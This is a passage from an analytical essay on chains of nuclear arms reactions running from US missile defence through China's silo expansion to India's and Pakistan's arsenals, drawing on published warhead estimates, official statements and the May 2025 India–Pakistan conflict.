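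- Silos are an expensive way to defeat interceptors. Manoeuvring weapons and decoys would do it more cheaply, and Russia has chosen to develop new delivery systems.
- Many Chinese nuclear experts did not expect the buildup, and some still do not understand its military purpose.
- Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials denied a major expansion, when they could have blamed the United States.

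The experts' surprise seems to be the strongest of this evidence, and it is a problem for Fravel and colleagues. If the people who write about nuclear strategy in China did not expect the silos, their writings may reveal little about why Xi approved them. The other three points are weaker. China had much less money in 1983 and 2002, and a reaction can take decades. It began developing the DF-41 in the late 1990s and fielded it around 2020. Zhao grants that silos help against a disarming strike, and China has also tried evasion, testing a weapon in 2021 that flew around the world before releasing a glide vehicle. Zhao himself writes that Beijing issued the denials to deflect pressure and buy time, which it might want to do whatever its motive for the expansion.

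Zhao bases his explanation on what Xi has told the armed forces. In December 2012, weeks after taking power, Xi told China's missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. He made it a full military service in 2015, told it to speed up in 2016, and in March 2021 ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. Zhao argues that Xi expected American hostility to grow as China caught up, and believes a larger arsenal will persuade Washington to accept China's rise and live with it peacefully. The resulting tension then seemed to confirm Xi's expectation of growing hostility.

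On this account, China reacts more to perceived American hostility than to American interceptors. Most of the buildup would belong in the grievance term of Richardson's equations, and removing a few interceptors would change little. American steps with no direct military purpose could matter more. Zhao notes that tighter export controls have added to Beijing's fears. It would count against his view if China kept building at full speed through several years of good relations, or if it slowed down when the United States limited missile defence while relations stayed bad.

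### Prestige, imitation and war over Taiwan

Chinese leaders have long linked nuclear weapons to status. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China could not have been called an influential major power without them, and Xi described them in 2016 as a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. Some of China's forces are easier to explain by status than by a careful plan for retaliation. Around 2017, China restored its bombers' nuclear role, giving it land, sea and air nuclear forces like those of the United States and Russia. But the bombers lack intercontinental range, and Kristensen and colleagues assign them only about 20 warheads. The first submarines of China's current class were far noisier than the quietest American and Russian ones, and the JL-3 missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where the submarines have their main base.

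Imitation is hard to separate from fear as a motive, because copying an established design is also a quick way to get a safer force. If China retired its bombers and noisy submarines and spent the money on mobile missiles, prestige and imitation would look much less important as explanations. Prestige also does not easily explain the timing of the expansion, since every Chinese leader since Mao has valued nuclear weapons for status, yet the arsenal stayed small for more than fifty years.

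Kakihara (2026), a review of these debates, includes another possibility: China wants a nuclear shield for conventional operations. A larger arsenal might discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, for example. The Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to limit outside involvement in a conventional war and is probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. Such weapons are ambiguous evidence, because China could also want them to counter American low-yield weapons. The shield explanation would be hard to defend if China never planned or trained to use its nuclear and conventional forces together.

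### Kroenig's doubts about arms races

In *Arms racing under nuclear tripolarity*, Kroenig (2022) argues that action-reaction arms races are usually unlikely and that none has occurred since the Cold War. He points out that the United States does not try to match Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and that China was content with a small arsenal for decades. He also thinks the particular weapons China is developing do not look like a response to American nuclear forces, and he attributes the recent buildups in all three countries largely to other causes.

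Kroenig tests a narrow version of the idea, in which states match each other warhead for warhead. A state with a response ratio of 0.3 reacts without matching, and in the survivability calculation China builds in response to American interceptors and missile accuracy, regardless of how many warheads the United States has. His evidence therefore counts more against matching than against reaction. Repeated cases of China changing its plans soon after a particular American deployment, and adopting weapons suited to defeating it, would contradict him. He accepts that the United States, Russia and China could race to build long-range forces.

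The evidence suggests that American weapons explain much about the kind of force China is building, including its remote silos, early warning and ways around missile defence. They explain the size and timing of the buildup less well, and Xi's leadership probably matters more for those. American weapons do influence China's buildup, but nobody has good grounds for quantifying how much.

### How China's growth affects American plans

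China's buildup also gives the United States an argument for more warheads, because American war plans have typically aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces and each new silo is a possible target. In 2021 Admiral Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the United States would soon face two "strategic peer adversaries" at the same time. Kristensen and colleagues reject the word "peer" because even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile. Kroenig wants the United States to keep sizing its forces to fit its existing strategy, and he would rather accept an arms race than a greater risk that deterrence fails.

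The slowdown in Chinese production has done little to calm this debate. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, calls the report that announced the slowdown "even more dire" than earlier ones. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, a later head of Strategic Command, as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate", but China did not outpace the forecasts from 1984 and 1999. So far the debate has not visibly enlarged the American stockpile, which the Federation of American Scientists put at about 3,700 warheads in both 2025 and 2026. However, the end of the New START treaty in February 2026 removed the legal limit on deployed warheads.

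### Golden Dome

Washington used to maintain that its homeland defences were not meant for Chinese missiles. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. The official case for the system names "near-peer competitors" alongside rogue states, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. The order could well affect what China does next, but it cannot have caused China to build the silos, because digging began almost five years earlier.

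The Pentagon aims to have a first version of Golden Dome working by summer 2028 and the whole system by 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The programme office estimates the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025 but has not settled the 2027 budget. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion, nearly all of it outside regular appropriations. Senate appropriators have proposed about $9.8 billion in regular appropriations. In late November the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more in the meantime, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

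The orbiting interceptors may never be built in large numbers. Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, conceded in April that they might cost too much, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome’s 12-figure spending* (2026). The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors, which would account for more than 60% of the total cost but could engage only ten targets at once. The CBO concluded that the whole shield would probably still fail to stop an all-out attack.

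Even a limited shield matters a great deal, though, if few Chinese missiles survive a first strike. In the survivability calculation, China would need 100 extra missiles to offset a shield's ability to stop ten more warheads if a tenth of its force survives to launch, or about 18 if 55% does. China would also have to decide whether to build them long before anyone knew if the shield worked, and the missiles would remain even if the United States cancelled the system in 2032.

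The United States might then respond. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates how large and expensive a constellation of interceptors would have to be for different adversaries' missile forces. If Washington sized the constellation to stop Chinese missiles, it would have a reason to enlarge it each time China added more. Golden Dome also weakens one of Zhao's arguments, since he wrote in 2024 that American improvements had been gradual.

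### How much India matters to China

India does not appear to be a major cause of China's buildup. Kristensen and colleagues list improvements in the Indian, Russian and American arsenals among several possible reasons for the silos. But they assign more than 400 Chinese warheads to intercontinental missiles and only about 100 to regional ones, which can also reach Russia and American bases. If India were China's main concern, it would not need 320 silos for missiles with a range of about 11,000 kilometres. This supports Sood's view that India is a minor consideration for China. If China added regional missile brigades after Indian missile tests, without any change in American forces, that would be evidence against Sood's view.

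The DF-26 matters most for India, the next link in the chain. By the Pentagon's count, China had 18 launchers for it in 2018 and now has about 300. The missile can hit American bases on Guam and in Northeast Asia, as well as all of India. Most of the launchers probably have conventional missions, but Indian planners cannot easily tell which ones do. If China built the DF-26 mainly to target American bases, it has created a security trilemma, in which arming against the United States makes a third state, India, less secure.

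## How India responds to China's nuclear forces

The DF-26 is only the latest Chinese missile that can hit India. China could already reach the whole country before India had a usable nuclear weapon. India's present forces may therefore be a reaction to China's recent expansion, or a late attempt to match the forces China fielded decades ago. American weapons could affect Pakistan through China and India only if India is reacting to the recent expansion.

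### The 1964 and 1974 tests

China's annexation of Tibet, which began in 1950, brought Chinese troops to India's northern frontier. India decisively lost a short border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. Tellis (2022) writes in *Striking Asymmetries* that India's leaders put more effort into seeking foreign security guarantees than into building a bomb, and only reluctantly let their scientists study a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2016) gives the simplest version of the security explanation, which is that India failed to get the guarantees and had no option but to arm.

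The timing of India's program does not fit this explanation well. India first tested a device in 1974, ten years after China, and Tellis does not regard that device as a usable weapon. India then slowed the work for several years. It sped the work up again in the late 1980s, when Pakistan was close to having a bomb, and began to turn its designs into weapons around 1992. China had tested a thermonuclear weapon within three years of its first explosion, so a government responding mainly to China would probably not have waited so long.

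India's scientists had also wanted the option of building a bomb before China posed a nuclear threat. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the atomic programme, believed by the end of the Second World War that India might one day need nuclear weapons. The first stage of his plan for generating electricity produced plutonium, which gave India a route to a bomb whatever China did. After China's test he lobbied openly for a bomb, but Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed him only to explore peaceful nuclear explosions. George Perkovich, who wrote a history of the programme, attributes it more to the scientists and the wish for international standing than to any military threat. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test largely for domestic political reasons.

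China's test probably gave Bhabha's side an argument it had lacked, but Pakistan better explains when India turned its nuclear option into an arsenal. When India tested weapons openly in 1998, it relied on aircraft and short-range missiles of little use against China. Tellis doubts that India had more than about two dozen plutonium cores ready, a number that Indians had earlier judged enough to deter Pakistan.

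### Weapons that can reach China

India has since moved a growing part of its effort towards China. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| Weapon | Launchers | Range | Warheads | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 | 1,600–1,850 km | 48 | Pakistan; parts of China |
| Prithvi-II and Agni-I | 40 | 250 to over 700 km | 40 | Pakistan |
| Agni-II | 16 | over 2,000 km | 16 | Pakistan; parts of China |
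| Agni-III and Agni-IV | 24 | over 3,200 km | 24 | Much of China, if based near enough |
| Agni-V | 8 | over 5,000 km | 24 | All of China |
| K-15 submarine missile | 4 tubes, 3 missiles each | 700 km | 12 | Targets near the coast |
| In store for new missiles | – | – | 26 | – |

The Agni-V's longer range makes it less vulnerable as well as more threatening. India would have to place an Agni-III close to the border to cover China, and Chinese forces could destroy it more easily there. India can keep an Agni-V deep inside the country.

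In March 2024 India carried out its first MIRV test, flying an Agni-V missile with several re-entry vehicles. If each missile carried three warheads, the few that survived an attack could do far more damage and would be harder to stop. Tellis thinks China's missile defences are, for now, mainly useful against regional rivals such as India. If he is right, China's interceptors pose the same problem for India that America's pose for China.

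The MIRVs also raise the estimate of India's warheads. Kristensen and Korda credit each of the eight Agni-V launchers with up to three warheads. If each carried only one, their total for India would be about 174 instead of 190.

India is also putting missiles in sealed canisters, which protect them and make them quicker to launch. It is building ballistic missile submarines as well. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) cites Indian media reports that INS *Aridhaman* entered service on 3 April, though the government has not officially announced it. A third submarine makes it much easier to keep one at sea at all times. India expects a fourth in 2027. The third and fourth have eight missile tubes each, twice as many as the first two.

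India has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. But a submarine on patrol cannot return to port to collect warheads, and a sealed canister may already contain one. Kristensen and Korda infer from the patrols and canisters that India may occasionally arm one submarine. They estimate that India may now deploy about 12 warheads, but attach "considerable uncertainty" to the figure. Nobody outside the Indian government has reported seeing the warheads on board.

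Even if the estimate is right, these 12 warheads do little to deter China. The number matches the load of INS *Arihant*, the only submarine that carries the K-15. That missile has a range of 700 kilometres and cannot reach any large Chinese city from the Bay of Bengal. The K-4, with a range of 3,500 kilometres, could reach one from much safer waters. India has test-launched the K-4 twice from a submarine, most recently in December 2025, but the missile probably needs more tests. For now, India's most ready weapons would be more useful against Pakistan, whose planners have their own reasons to worry about Indian submarines and MIRVs.

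### Why India has not matched China's numbers

India's declared aim is assured retaliation, which means that enough of its warheads must survive a nuclear attack to do damage the attacker would find unacceptable. The number that must survive does not depend directly on the size of the attacker's arsenal.

The survivability calculation for China's missiles also applies to India. Suppose India wants ten warheads to land on Chinese cities and expects 40% of its long-range warheads to survive a first strike. It needs 25 warheads, even if China doubles its arsenal but reserves all the new missiles for the United States. If China gets better at finding Indian launchers and halves the surviving share to 20%, and can also intercept ten warheads, India needs 100. India could then reduce that number to 40 by moving enough warheads to submarines to raise the surviving share to 50%.

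So India's response ratio could be zero for Chinese warheads and high for Chinese accuracy, surveillance and missile defence. Tellis makes a similar argument without numbers. He writes that Indian officials never tied the size of their arsenal to a rival's, but left it open because a rival's improvements could reduce the share of Indian weapons that would survive an attack. After the 1998 tests, Indian strategists proposed "minimum" deterrents ranging from 60 to 300 weapons.

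The doctrine alone would be weak evidence of restraint. The Arms Control Association's *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* attributes India's promises of a minimal force partly to conviction and partly to a wish to calm foreign criticism of the 1998 tests. India's slow production of weapons is stronger evidence, because it could have built them much faster.

The view is also common among people who have run the programme. For *Assessing India's Perceptions of China's Nuclear Expansion* (2025), Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan spent April to August 2023 interviewing two scholars and 19 retired officials and officers, including two former heads of the command that oversees India's nuclear arsenal. (She is not the Rajesh Rajagopalan who wrote the Indian paper for Brookings.) All the interviewees thought India should respond to China in some way, but many rejected a "numbers game" and preferred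 longer-range missiles, submarines and MIRVs. She cautions that retired officials may not speak for the present government.

Some of her interviewees wanted more warheads. They pointed out that China might have 1,000 by 2030 and that Chinese warheads are about five times as powerful as Indian ones. A few feared that China could one day destroy India's arsenal in a first strike. One proposal was a modest increase to about 250 warheads. That would now mean adding 60, fewer than China would have to add each year to reach 1,000 by 2030. The difference in explosive power is a stronger argument for expansion than the difference in numbers, since weaker warheads do less damage and India may need more of them. But that difference is decades old, so it gives India no new reason to react.

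Other Indian critics want to change the doctrine. The Sunday Guardian has called it "woefully insufficient" for deterring both China and Pakistan. Arun Sahgal, writing for the Delhi Policy Group, a think tank, argues that India's conventional forces are strong enough to allow a policy of no first use against Pakistan, but that they are weaker than China's. He asks whether India needs the kind of leverage against China that Pakistan seeks against India. Tellis, however, credits India with significant conventional advantages over both neighbours. If he is right, India needs nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack, and a small force may be enough. If Sahgal is right, India has a reason to want nuclear weapons that could also stop a conventional invasion, and the requirements of assured retaliation would no longer limit its arsenal in the same way.

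States may compare warhead totals partly out of habit. Basrur (2022), in *The Shadow of the Conventional Past*, argues that thinking from before the nuclear age still shapes how nuclear states compete. In a tank battle the larger force has an obvious advantage, but a state that can already destroy its rival's main cities gains much less from extra warheads.

### Laboratories, budgets and civilian control

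Some of India's choices are easier to explain by its institutions. Kristensen and Korda count six types of land-based nuclear missile for only 88 launchers, and India is developing two more types. One would expect this if the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons developer, tends to build whatever it has learned to build. A government alarmed by China would more naturally buy many more Agni-Vs, yet India has about eight launchers for them. Some of the variety has an innocent explanation, since engineers often extend a missile's range in stages and India still needs the older types for Pakistan. But Rana (2026), in *Missiles for a long war*, finds a similar imbalance in sophisticated conventional missiles, which India can design and test but has a harder time manufacturing at a sustained rate.

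Civilian control has probably kept India's arsenal smaller. As Tellis describes, civilian agencies have kept the plutonium cores and weapon assemblies, while the armed services have managed the missiles and aircraft. Officers therefore have less say over what nuclear weapons are for, and less opportunity to ask for a force that could fight a nuclear war. Fitting warheads to missiles in advance would weaken this separation, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that India seemed to be "pre-mating" some of its warheads in this way.

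The slow growth of India's arsenal also reflects a decision about priorities more than a physical limit. Electricity generation receives most of the atomic energy budget and attracts the best scientists. India makes its weapons plutonium mainly in one research reactor, Dhruva, which produces 16 to 20 kilograms a year by Tellis's estimate. That is enough for roughly three warheads, at about six kilograms each. India could produce far more in eight power reactors that it kept outside international inspection under its 2008 agreement with the United States. It has generally chosen not to, partly because this would use more fuel and wear out the refuelling machines.

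The wish for status can encourage India to build new missiles, but it can also restrain India. Business Today's *Ballistic shields, MIRVs & hypersonics* (2026) describes India as joining "elite ranks" with its recent missile work, and a government can enjoy such praise whether or not the weapons respond to Chinese ones. But several of Rajagopalan's interviewees also valued no first use because it makes India look responsible.

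### Did the silo fields change India's plans?

American researchers revealed China's new silo fields in mid-2021, which provides a rough test of the link between China's nuclear forces and India's. The test is reasonably fair because Indian analysts rely heavily on Western open sources. One former military official told Rajagopalan that India cannot monitor China's nuclear modernisation on its own.

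Most of what India has fielded since the discovery of China's silo fields was already under way. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, described an emerging force of aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines, with several submarines thought to be under construction. India's MIRV test came less than three years after the discovery, very little time to start and complete such a programme. Calls for a tougher response also predated the discovery. In April 2021, Bommakanti and Desai (2021), in *China’s Nuclear Ambiguity and its Implications for India*, urged India to consider changing its posture and to add cyber, electronic and space weapons.

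The discovery of the silos did not visibly change India's course either. Rajagopalan found that the scale of China's expansion had surprised Indian experts, but the government had made no public response and her interviewees disagreed on what it should do. Rajesh Rajagopalan advised Indians in July 2021 to watch the silos closely without panicking. The Federation of American Scientists put India's stockpile at about 172 warheads in September 2024. The current estimate of 190 looks like a faster rise, but nearly all of the difference would disappear if each Agni-V carried a single warhead.

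Tellis offers the best explanation for this. He argues that India would be building up against China even without China's current modernisation, because India has long been vulnerable to Chinese nuclear threats and wants to correct that. On this view, India is responding mostly to the arsenal China already had. Its buildup would continue for years, but China's recent additions would cause little of it.

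The test is less conclusive for two reasons. Former diplomats told Rajagopalan of an internal Indian assessment, apparently from the mid- to late 2000s, that China was already exploring a nuclear expansion, so some Indian programmes from before 2021 might be early reactions to that expansion. Five years is also a short time for a government to plan and build new submarines or missiles, so a reaction to the silos may not be visible yet.

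If India started making weapons plutonium in its power reactors, or ordered many more Agni-Vs than planned, that would be strong evidence of a delayed reaction. Rajagopalan thinks a Chinese arsenal of more than 1,000 warheads might push India into some expansion, though not a matching one. She considers renewed Chinese nuclear testing the most likely trigger. If China tested, India would almost certainly test too, partly to settle old doubts about whether its 1998 tests worked.

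### How China sees India

Chinese officials rarely discuss India as a nuclear rival. When India tested an Agni-IV in August 2026, Xinhua's *India test-fires medium-range ballistic missile* (2026) reported the launch in two sentences, without commenting on its purpose. *Plus Ça Change* (Dalton, 2022) sees only one clear nuclear dyad in the region, India and Pakistan, and points out that nuclear weapons were absent from the recent tensions on the Chinese–Indian border. In 2020 those tensions led to the first deaths there in more than four decades, and both countries then sent large forces to the area.

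A brief from the Delhi Policy Group argues that China increasingly takes India's nuclear forces into account without admitting it, although China's rivalry with the United States still determines its thinking. Tellis adds that China has assigned some of its missiles to Indian targets. However, most of the evidence that China is growing more concerned comes from Indian and American analysts, and the Indian ones may tend to overestimate how much their country worries Beijing. The K-4 could change China's view more than another few dozen Indian warheads would, because it would let India threaten Chinese cities from submarines that are hard to find.

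## How Pakistan responds to India's nuclear forces

An Indian submarine that can threaten Chinese cities from the Bay of Bengal can also threaten Karachi from the Arabian Sea. Pakistan does not trust India's declared doctrine, so its planners judge Indian weapons by what they can do. The Pakistani paper in Einhorn and Sidhu's report argues that India's most advanced, accurate and ready missiles would work better against Pakistan than against China. If Pakistan builds weapons in response to these missiles, a Chinese buildup can affect Pakistan through India. But India also has much stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan would want nuclear weapons to offset them even if China had no nuclear weapons.

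### Answers to missile defence, submarines and MIRVs

The table draws on *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) and on the SIPRI estimates for January 2026. Pakistan has tested all three weapons in the table but has probably deployed none of them.

| Indian development | Pakistan's answer | Range | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Ababeel, a ballistic missile meant to carry MIRVs | 2,200 km | Successful tests in 2017 and 2023; unconfirmed reports of a failure in August 2025 |
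| Missile submarines | Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile | 450 km | Tests in 2017 and 2018, none announced since |
| Possible bases on the Andaman and Nicobar Islands | Shaheen-III, a ballistic missile | 2,750 km | Latest test in April 2022 |
| MIRVs | No specific weapon; perhaps higher readiness | – | A proposal only |

Pakistan first flew its Ababeel missile seven years before India's first MIRV test, so that test did not prompt Ababeel's development. Pakistan's government said the missile was meant to cope with the spread of missile defences in the region. Suppose Pakistan expects 12 missiles to survive an Indian attack, and India can intercept six warheads. Six warheads get through if each missile carries one, and 30 get through if each carries three. To get 30 through with single-warhead missiles, Pakistan would need 36 missiles to survive. India would have reason to want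 missile defences even if Pakistan were its only rival, so China accounts for at most part of Pakistan's reaction.

Pakistan's government said it developed the Babur-3 missile to match India's land, air and sea nuclear forces, and because India was bringing nuclear weapons into the Indian Ocean. Kristensen and colleagues expect Pakistan to put it on its three Agosta-90B diesel-electric submarines. Eight newer Chinese-designed submarines, the Hangor class, might carry it later. The first of these has entered service and fired a conventional anti-ship missile in September, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan Navy's new submarine conducts first live anti-ship missile firing* (2026). Pakistan has not announced a Babur-3 test for eight years, while India has put a third missile submarine into service. Either the missile is technically difficult or the Indian submarines alarm Pakistan less than its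 statements suggest.

Khalid Kidwai, who used to run Pakistan's nuclear planning, said Pakistan chose a range of 2,750 kilometres for the Shaheen-III missile so that it could hit the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might base weapons. Even with that range, Pakistan would have to launch the missile from close to the Indian border to reach the islands.

MIRVs threaten Pakistan because it keeps its missiles in few places, possibly eight or nine garrisons. India's eight Agni-V launchers could not cover nine garrisons with one warhead per missile, but with three per missile they could aim two warheads at every garrison and have six left. The added danger is smaller than this suggests, because India already has 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can hit Pakistan, and Pakistan would probably move its launchers out of their garrisons in a crisis.

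Pakistan, which stores its warheads apart from their launchers, might respond by making its weapons readier for use. Khan (2026), a researcher at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, argues that India's shift towards deployed warheads gives Pakistan an incentive to deploy its own, and that Pakistan might consider launching on warning. His estimate that India could deploy as many as 72 warheads assumes that its second and third submarines carry short-range K-15 missiles, three to a tube. But Kristensen and Korda report that India is equipping both submarines for the larger K-4, one to a tube, which would reduce the estimate to 48.

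Khan's proposal starts from SIPRI's uncertain estimate of India's deployed warheads, and it is not Pakistani policy. If Pakistan adopted it, the reaction would be dangerous and would not appear in any count of warheads.

### India's army and the Nasr missile

Nasr, Pakistan's shortest-range nuclear missile, has no connection to China. Its range of about 70 kilometres is too short to reach strategic targets in India, and Pakistan apparently intends to use it against invading troops. One garrison that seems to house it is about 60 kilometres from the border.

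Kidwai said in 2015 that Nasr was "born out of a compulsion". He said some Indians were looking for room to fight a conventional war despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He was referring to "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan to send eight or nine brigades, roughly 32,000 to 36,000 troops, into Pakistan within two to four days. India would hope to avoid nuclear retaliation by keeping the attack quick and shallow.

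Indians and Pakistanis disagree about whether this plan was ever real. In the Indian paper for Brookings, Rajesh Rajagopalan writes that the army proposed it as a response to terrorist attacks, but that it never had enough political support and the government formally disavowed it. In the Pakistani paper, Syed Muhammad Ali cites India's mobile armoured units, airlift and forward garrisons as evidence that India was putting the plan into practice. He adds that India spent four times as much as Pakistan on defence in 1998 and almost seven times as much by 2016.

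The two accounts also start at different points. The Indian account begins with Pakistan sponsoring terrorism under the protection of its nuclear weapons, which leads India to look for a way to punish it. The Pakistani account begins with India arming far beyond its needs and supporting insurgents in Pakistan, which leads Pakistan to look for a cheap way to stop a stronger army. Both accounts probably describe a real motive, and both can explain why Pakistan built Nasr without reference to China.

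Pakistan calls its resulting doctrine "full spectrum deterrence". As Kidwai described it in 2023, Pakistan has strategic, operational and tactical nuclear weapons with ranges from "zero meters" to 2,750 kilometres, and can target cities, Indian nuclear forces or troops on the battlefield. The short-range weapons are mainly meant to counter India's army, while some of the longest-range ones are meant to reach Indian nuclear forces that might otherwise be out of range. Imitation may also have shaped the doctrine. Kristensen and colleagues cite a study which found that Pakistan had partly copied NATO's Cold War strategy of flexible response without necessarily understanding how it would work.

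### How much of the arsenal each cause explains

SIPRI's count of warheads for each weapon allows a rough estimate. The grouping below is by each weapon's most likely purpose.

| Main purpose | Weapons | Warheads | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an Indian ground attack | Nasr; perhaps also Abdali and Ghaznavi, with ranges of 200–300 km | 24 to 50 | 14–29% |
| General deterrence of India | Aircraft, Shaheen-I and II, Ghauri and Babur; otherwise Abdali and Ghaznavi | 112 to 138 | 66–81% |
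| Answering newer Indian forces that China may have prompted | Shaheen-III; none yet for Ababeel or Babur-3 | about 8, in storage | 5% |

On this estimate, Pakistan would have nearly the same arsenal today if China had never begun its recent expansion. But the warhead count understates the effect on development work, since three of Pakistan's main new missiles are in the last group. It also leaves out any effect of China's original bomb. Pakistan traces its nuclear programme to India's 1974 test, so if China's bomb was a major cause of that test, it was also an indirect cause of Pakistan's whole arsenal. That chain would be much older than the one from American missile defence through China's silos to Pakistan.

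Pakistan had enough fissile material in early 2024 to build, in theory, 308 to 569 simple warheads, more than it has built. It has also blocked talks on a treaty to stop making such material. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2023) estimated that the stockpile could reach about 200 warheads by 2025, but it has stayed at about 170. The 2025 survey moved that forecast to the late 2020s and projected that the arsenal will level off as current programmes finish, unless India greatly expands its nuclear arsenal or further builds up its conventional forces.

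### The army, its budget and national pride

The army has more control over nuclear weapons in Pakistan than in India. A committee chaired by the prime minister formally makes nuclear policy, but the Strategic Plans Division handles most of the work. A former official of the division has written that it directs weapon development, storage, budgets, operational planning and arms control. The same organisation therefore judges how many weapons Pakistan needs, manages the money for them and advises on whether to limit them.

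A constitutional amendment in 2025 strengthened the army's position. It gave the army chief, Asim Munir, command of all the armed services and full command of the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). It also created a commander for nuclear forces. Himal Southasian reported that this commander must be an army officer, and according to the European Union's asylum agency, the commander answers to the army's chain of command.

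The variety of Pakistan's missiles suggests that its weapons developers have some influence. Pakistan has seven types of land-based nuclear missile for 126 launchers. The liquid-fuelled Ghauri takes longer to prepare and is more vulnerable than the solid-fuelled Shaheen-II, which also flies further. But if the army wanted the largest possible nuclear force, it would probably have used more of its spare fissile material. Money may limit the size of the force. Ali describes nuclear weapons as a cost-effective way to offset India's growing economic and conventional advantage, which is also an argument for buying no more of them than necessary.

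Pakistani officials speak with pride about their nuclear weapons. In 2024 Kidwai said that the weapons let Pakistan's leaders "look straight into the Indian eye and never blink". A defence minister boasted in 2016 that the world recognised Pakistan's superiority in tactical weapons. Pride helps explain why no Pakistani government would give up the arsenal, but Cold Start explains much better why Pakistan built a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres.

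### The May 2025 conflict

On 22 April 2025 gunmen attacked Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. In May India launched conventional missile strikes on Pakistani military sites, and the two countries exchanged fire for several days. The Pakistani air force and military engineers later advertised repair contracts, which indicate what India hit. The damaged sites included Masroor air base, home to Mirage squadrons that probably have a nuclear role, and the Sargodha complex, which includes a missile training garrison. Kristensen and Korda say India struck air and missile bases that they believe have nuclear missions, though both countries deliberately kept the fighting conventional.

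Local videos also suggested an explosion at the Kirana Hills, part of the Sargodha complex, where tunnels may lead to stored missiles. An Indian air marshal denied that India had targeted the site. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion may have been unintentional.

Pakistan signalled with its nuclear forces, but not very clearly. On 3 May it tested the nuclear-capable Abdali missile and announced a range of 450 kilometres, up from the 180 it had given before. On 10 May the prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the committee that oversees nuclear weapons. The defence minister first played the meeting down and then said it had never happened.

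India attacked with missiles rather than the ground forces that Nasr was meant to stop, so the conflict did not test Kidwai's claim that tactical weapons had ruled out serious military operations. It did show that Pakistan's nuclear weapons could not prevent strikes on some of its most sensitive bases. In *How the Bomb Failed to Deliver Security in Pakistan*, Tasleem argues that the experience shifted the country's attention towards conventional military power.

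On 13 August 2025, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command. It will operate conventional missiles that can strike far behind the front (Dawn, *New ‘rocket force’ to bolster strike capability*, 2025). A security official said, "It is obvious that it is meant for India" (Chronicle.lu, 2025). The Diplomat (2025) traces the decision to India's use of the BrahMos cruise missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

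The new command has developed quickly. Its weapons include guided rockets with ranges of 140 and 400 kilometres and a 750-kilometre cruise missile. In October 2026, the army tested an extended-range rocket meant to get past missile defences, according to *Pakistan test-fires extended-range hypersonic missile* (Ahmed, 2026). In November, it tested a supersonic cruise missile, according to *Pakistan Army successfully tests Fatah-3 supersonic cruise missile* (Dunya News, 2026).

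Pakistan's new conventional missile force is the clearest recent case of Pakistan reacting to India. Pakistan announced the force three months after India's strikes, chose weapons like those India had used and named India as the reason. But the sequence started in Kashmir, and the reaction added no nuclear warheads. The Strategic Plans Division still controls the nuclear-capable missiles, according to Arab News' *Pakistan test-fires Fatah-4 missile, boosting conventional strike capability*. Separating the two forces could reduce the risk that India mistakes a conventional attack for a nuclear one, if India can tell the missiles apart in flight.

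### Chinese help

China also strengthens Pakistan directly, which makes the chain a loop. Their well-documented conventional arms trade includes the JF-17 fighter, which they produce jointly. Pakistan has more than 100 of them. Under a deal Pakistan approved in 2015, China builds four Hangor-class submarines and Pakistan builds another four in Karachi. China has also sold Pakistan nuclear power reactors.

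Some of this equipment may eventually have a nuclear role. Photographs from 2023 show a JF-17 carrying what looked like the Ra'ad, an air-launched cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues still consider the evidence too weak to say that the aircraft has a nuclear mission.

The evidence that China directly helped with nuclear-capable missiles is less complete. China reportedly supplied the eight-axle launch vehicle for Shaheen-III. In September 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on a Beijing company that it accused of helping Pakistan obtain test equipment for Shaheen-III and Ababeel. If both claims are right, Chinese suppliers helped with two of the missiles that Pakistan is developing in response to Indian forces. That would not prove that Beijing planned the help, since companies also sell equipment to make money. Dalton had found little firm evidence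 by 2013 that China was still helping with the weapons programme itself.

India can react to China's help for Pakistan without knowing China's motive. Rajagopalan wrote that close Chinese–Pakistani cooperation had led Indian officials to consider the possibility of a two-front war. Chinese help to Pakistan could therefore make India arm more even if China's own arsenal stopped growing.

### Could Pakistan's missiles reach the United States?

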